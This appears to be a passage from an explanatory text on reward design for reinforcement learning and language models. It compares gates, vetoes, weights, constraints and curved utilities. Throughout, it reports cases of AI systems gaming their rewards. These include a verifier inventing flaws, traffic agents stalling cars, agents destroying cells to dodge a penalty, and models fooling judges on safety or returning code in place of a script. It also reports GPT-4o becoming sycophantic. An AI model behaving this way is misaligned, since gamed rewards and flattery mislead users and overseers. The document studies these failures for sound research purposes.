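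The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published a reward that combines a gate, a sum and a product. It has no length term, but it shows how a designer can treat a secondary objective that still matters when the main task fails. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a mathematical proof and then assess its own work. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

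The format term is a gate, so an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. A separate verifier model scores the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures whether the written assessment identifies real problems and justifies its score.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurately calls it correct | 1 |
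| Correct | Wrongly calls it fatally flawed | At most 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Accurately explains the flaws | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Wrongly calls it correct | 0 |

Unlike a short wrong answer, a failed proof with an honest account of its flaws is useful, and the sum lets the model earn something for it. A gate on correctness would remove this incentive to admit failure. The model still has no reason to fail on purpose. Deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting it earns 0.24, while an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ can earn up to $0.24 + 0.52p$ on average, even if the model always reports a fatal flaw. Ignoring intermediate scores and differences in the quality of the assessment, the model does better by calling its proof correct only when $p$ is above one half.

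While training the verifier, Shao and colleagues realised that it could earn full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. They therefore multiplied its reward by $R_{\text{meta}}$, so that a correct score earns no reward if the explanation is completely wrong. After this change, the average quality of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The model that measured this improvement also supplied the reward during training, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to satisfy that model.

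## When the penalty stands for safety: a weight, a veto or a limit

Most designers will trade some electricity for a faster delivery. When a penalty stands for injuries, damage or dishonesty, they may want to rule out such trades or allow them only within narrow bounds. They can put a weight on the harm, use it as a veto on the rest of the reward, or set a limit on it.

Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. By road, it delivers 100 parcels a day with no risk to anyone. Through a schoolyard, it delivers 130 but has a 20% chance each day of injuring someone. If each parcel earns 1 and an injury costs $w$, the schoolyard has the higher expected reward when

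$$130 - 0.2w > 100, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w < 150.$$

A weight of 200 keeps the robot on the road when the shortcut is worth 30 parcels. If the shortcut were worth 50, the robot would take it at any weight below 250. In a weighted sum, each injury counts for a fixed number of parcels, so enough extra parcels can always outweigh it.

An enormous weight can instead remove the robot's incentive to work. If the road itself carried a daily risk of one in 10,000, a weight of a million would cancel the reward for all 100 parcels, and the robot would do just as well by staying at its dock.

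### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, COVID restrictions, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each one and scored them on the reward the designer intended. Four of the nine had the right objectives but the wrong weights. Only one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, made larger agents do worse on the intended reward. In Riverraid, underweighting a penalty did not make larger agents do worse, but longer training eventually lowered the intended reward.

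The other five rewards measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the simulation, and four of them lowered the intended reward. So in this small collection, a wrong measure was more dangerous than a wrong weight. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because one of the COVID rewards left out the political cost of restrictions, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

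Some of the failures appeared suddenly as Pan and colleagues made the agent's network larger without changing the reward. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars instead of for short journey times. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which left some passengers stuck but raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. The smaller networks had not found this way of scoring well. A designer who tests a weight on a weak agent therefore can't assume that the weight will be safe with a stronger one.

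Adjusting weights also can't add a requirement that the reward leaves out. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated humanoid that was meant to walk up to a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Under some rewards, including a human-designed one, it kicked or threw the package instead.

### Tuning the price of side effects

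In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a range of weights on a penalty for side effects. SafeLife is a grid of cells that live and die according to fixed rules. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area, or 1 point for each unwanted cell it removes. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward, and the researchers measure the damage to them separately.

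The agent received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With a penalty of 1 per cell, creating one new cell in the marked area offsets the penalty for disturbing three others. The table shows the share of the task completed and the damage to green patterns, where 1 is the maximum.

| Penalty per cell | Creating: task | Creating: damage | Removing: task | Removing: damage |
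|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley thought a penalty of 1 was a good compromise, although the agents were still far from safe. With larger penalties, many agents did so little that they ran out of time.

In other levels, the penalty made things worse. When an agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, and damage rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65. In removal levels where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level of random variation, to 0.91. The penalty counted the new cells as changes, so the agent had a reason to destroy them.

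This can't happen if the penalty measures the right damage and training finds the best policy. Let policy $A$ be best at weight $\lambda_1$ and policy $B$ at a higher weight $\lambda_2$, with task rewards $T$ and damage $D$. Then

$$T_A - \lambda_1 D_A \ge T_B - \lambda_1 D_B, \qquad T_B - \lambda_2 D_B \ge T_A - \lambda_2 D_A.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(D_A - D_B) \ge 0,$$

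so $B$ can't do more damage than $A$. If damage rises with the weight, the designer should therefore look for a fault in the measure or in training before trying another weight. SafeLife probably had both faults, because the researchers also report that the seemingly random penalties drowned out the task reward.

A later sweep, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, found no good compromise in the removal task. Penalties well below 0.35 made little difference. Above 0.35, task performance dropped quickly, while damage at first got worse too and fell to almost nothing only at still higher penalties. In the creation task, every agent scored lower than one that did nothing.

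That last result also depends on a price. The score was

$$75 \times \text{task} + 25\Big(1 - \frac{\text{steps}}{1000}\Big) - 200 \times \text{damage},$$

so completing the whole task makes up for 0.375 of damage. With a lower price on damage, some of the same agents might have beaten the idle one. Weights & Biases conclude that an abrupt trade-off like the one in the removal task calls for new techniques, not a better balance. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* took this approach: *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) replaces the count of changed cells with a penalty that encourages the agent to preserve its ability to earn a second, auxiliary reward.

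### A new reward that outweighs an old one

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

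OpenAI doesn't give its formula, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same.

| Reply | Primary score | User rating | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.54 |

The honest reply has the higher primary score, but if the designer adds the user rating with a weight above 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher overall. Multiplying the two scores also favours the flattering reply, because it is only slightly worse on the primary score and much better on the user rating. A gate that counted user ratings only for replies with a primary score of at least 0.7 would favour the honest reply, giving it 1.3 and the flattering one 0.6.

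OpenAI's tests before release had a related weakness. The company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. The later account added that problems like this could block a release. This veto applies to the finished model and is outside the reward, so training doesn't directly teach the model to get past it.

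### What a veto changes

A veto inside the reward sets it to zero whenever the safety score fails. This stops the agent from trading safety for reward if the harm is certain, but not if it is only possible. Suppose an injury cancels the delivery robot's reward for the day. The schoolyard route then has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 130 = 104$, which is still more than the road's 100. The veto is equivalent to a penalty of 130 parcels for an injury, and the robot takes the schoolyard route whenever that penalty is below 150. Cancelling the whole week's reward would be a large enough penalty to keep it on the road.

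With a veto, the model also gains more by fooling the judge about safety than about any other criterion. Suppose a language model's answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria and fails the tenth, safety. With an ordinary average it scores 0.9, and tricking the judge into passing it on safety would add 0.1. With a veto it scores 0, and the same trick would add 1. Making the answer safe would add just as much, so the model is likely to learn whichever is easier.

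Looking safe can be very easy. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give an answer a high score on a criterion even when it lacks the required information or action. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, subtracts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because an agent might omit it as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints. But a response that runs out of tokens earns a fixed −0.5, so an agent that gives no reasoning and earns less than 0.1 on the safety criteria would score higher by never finishing.

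Finally, a veto gives no guidance when every attempt fails. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group will fail together 66% of the time. They then all earn zero, so a method that compares answers within the group learns nothing from them. With a sum of reward and penalty, the less dangerous answers could still score higher.

### Vetoes in rubric rewards

When no program can check an answer, designers often have a second language model judge it against a rubric, a list of criteria. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this reward on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. It measures coverage, the score on the kind of detailed criteria used in training, and appropriateness, the score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training. A language model judged both.

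| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Changing the criteria's weights left appropriateness at 25.3, and making the answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

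The researchers could see part of the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how each reward changed. Under the sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming items, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8. The grouped reward therefore seems to have helped mainly by no longer rewarding padding.

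Partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did one overall score, so these results don't show that a strict veto is best. Putting every criterion into a single all-or-nothing group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage, and in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer then got the same reward. All the models trained on the rewards in the table also scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The grouped reward still adds the groups together, so the model could get a higher reward by writing more.

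Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use vetoes against loopholes that a model discovers during training. A user asks for the script of a sports broadcast, for example, and the rubric requires only "a script", so the model returns Python code. Their method compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a good reference answer, spots the trick and adds a rule against it. The reward becomes

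$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_j s_j,$$

where $r$ is the average score on the rubric and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer obeys added rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

With the veto, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, and 80.8 when the added rules were only averaged into the reward. But Li and colleagues warn that a veto also magnifies the effect of a badly written rule. When the method had no reference answers, people agreed with only 67% of its decisions about loopholes, compared with 99% when it had them. The model trained this way scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 of a model trained on the original rubric alone, though it did better than that model on a different test.

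*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a narrower veto. Most criteria earn partial credit. Only a confirmed violation of a criterion marked as a pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and the other criteria.

### A limit instead of a price

A designer may not know how many parcels an injury is worth but may know how much risk is acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them state this directly. The agent maximises its expected task return $J(\pi)$ under policy $\pi$, subject to an expected harm $C(\pi)$ of at most $d$. The standard approach turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

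$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the last bracket is positive, and a high enough price makes the policy unattractive. While the price is fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the agent can train on the step reward

$$r_t - \lambda c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the harm at that step. This is an ordinary weighted sum. The difference is that the algorithm keeps updating the weight:

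$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of the change. The price rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it is safely within it.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot allows a 1% risk of injury per day. When the weight on injuries is zero, the robot takes the shortcut through the schoolyard, where the risk is 20%, so the weight rises. Once the weight passes 150, the robot switches to the road, the risk drops to zero and the weight falls again. If the shortcut became worth 50 parcels instead of 30, the robot would switch at 250, and the designer wouldn't have to change anything.

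The penalty weight hovers around 150, where the two routes are equally good. The robot meets the limit exactly if it uses the schoolyard on one day in 20, but the children still face a 20% risk on that day, because the limit applies only to average harm. A limit of zero would keep the robot on the road, because the weight could never fall. But if the road also had a slight risk, the weight would keep rising until the robot stayed at its dock.

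Lee, Hong and Agrawal, in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested an adjustable weight of this kind, although their limit concerns the task and not harm. They train robots on a task reward $r$ plus a reward $h$ for helpful hints. The robot must do at least as well at the task as one trained on hints alone. The step reward is

$$(1+\alpha)\,r + h,$$

and $\alpha$ rises whenever the robot falls short. Across 29 simulated tasks, this did better than training on hints alone, while a weighted sum with a fixed weight did slightly worse than hints alone.

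Limits can also reduce tuning, because many of them have a physical meaning. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for several legged robots with only one reward weight left to tune.

### Limits that shrink future reward

Multipliers can make training unstable if their settings are wrong, and a walking robot may have dozens of limits. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid multipliers by shrinking the robot's future reward whenever it breaks a limit. The lunar robot described earlier trained with the same kind of factor. The agent maximises

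$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right],$$

where $\delta_k$ is 0 if the robot respects every limit at step $k$ and grows with the worst violation. For a soft limit, the largest possible $\delta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For a hard limit, it is 1, which removes all the remaining reward.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step has an expected return of about 100. One violation with $\delta = 0.05$ lowers that return by about 5, and repeating it at every step lowers the return to about 16. The loss depends on the robot's expected return, so a beginner that earns 0.1 per step loses only about 0.5 from one violation and has more freedom to explore than a skilled robot.

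Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. The table shows averages over four training runs, including the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

| Method | Task reward | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all future reward after any violation | 0 | – |
| Graded factor, every limit hard | 0 | – |
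| Penalties built into the policy update | 593 | 8% |
| Graded factor, hard and soft limits | 683 | 0.5% |

The first two methods learned nothing. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from. This is an extreme case of a veto's weakness, and it was solved by using a graded response to most violations instead of a veto.

As with the lunar robot, the factor works properly only if rewards aren't negative. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same method to train a robot to cross obstacles, so it adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and clips negative totals to zero.

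The designer still influences the balance between task and safety. Chane-Sane and colleagues rewarded a robot for following speed commands. On a real obstacle course, it succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they made the speed commands limits too, it succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

### Curved utilities and thresholds

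A weight charges the same for the hundredth unit of harm as for the first. A concave utility function, which flattens for gains and steepens for losses, charges more for each further unit. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas apply such a function to each objective and add the results, which acts like a softer form of improving whichever objective is worst. One function with this shape is

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

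The table shows how large a gain on the task would make up for a given harm.

| Harm | Gain needed with a plain sum | Gain needed with $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 594 |
| 3 | 3 | 194 million |

Enough task reward could still offset a serious harm, but the agent could hardly ever earn that much. Unlike a veto, the function also rewards an agent for reducing a harm from 3 to 2.

A threshold is simpler, because harm matters only once it passes a fixed level. An agent just inside the threshold has no reason to be safer. Smith and colleagues report that their curved function avoids problems that sometimes arise with thresholds. In a foraging simulation with an added resource that didn't run out, an agent using the function collected more of that resource while losing very little of the original one.

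Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping the objectives separate during learning, so that the agent can apply a curve, a threshold or a strict priority to them directly. An agent that has learned about each objective can also adapt almost immediately when the designer's priorities change, which an agent that has seen only a combined reward can't do. They also argue that training a general AI on a single number carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

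The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the curve or the threshold. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) explains that an agent avoids risk more strongly when its utility function bends more sharply. Small changes to the bend can have large effects. If the designer replaces $e^{-x}$ with $e^{-x/2}$ in the function above, the gain needed to offset a harm of 3 falls from 194 million to about 31. Measuring harm in units twice as large has the same effect.

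The designer must also decide whether to apply the function to the harm at each step or to the total harm. Three harms of 1 at separate steps give a total penalty of 5.2 if the function applies to each and 19.1 if it applies to their sum.

Such choices are easiest when a fact outside the reward determines them. Chane-Sane and colleagues set their torque limit at 3 newton metres because their robot's motors shouldn't exceed it, but there is no comparable figure for how much a language model may flatter its users.
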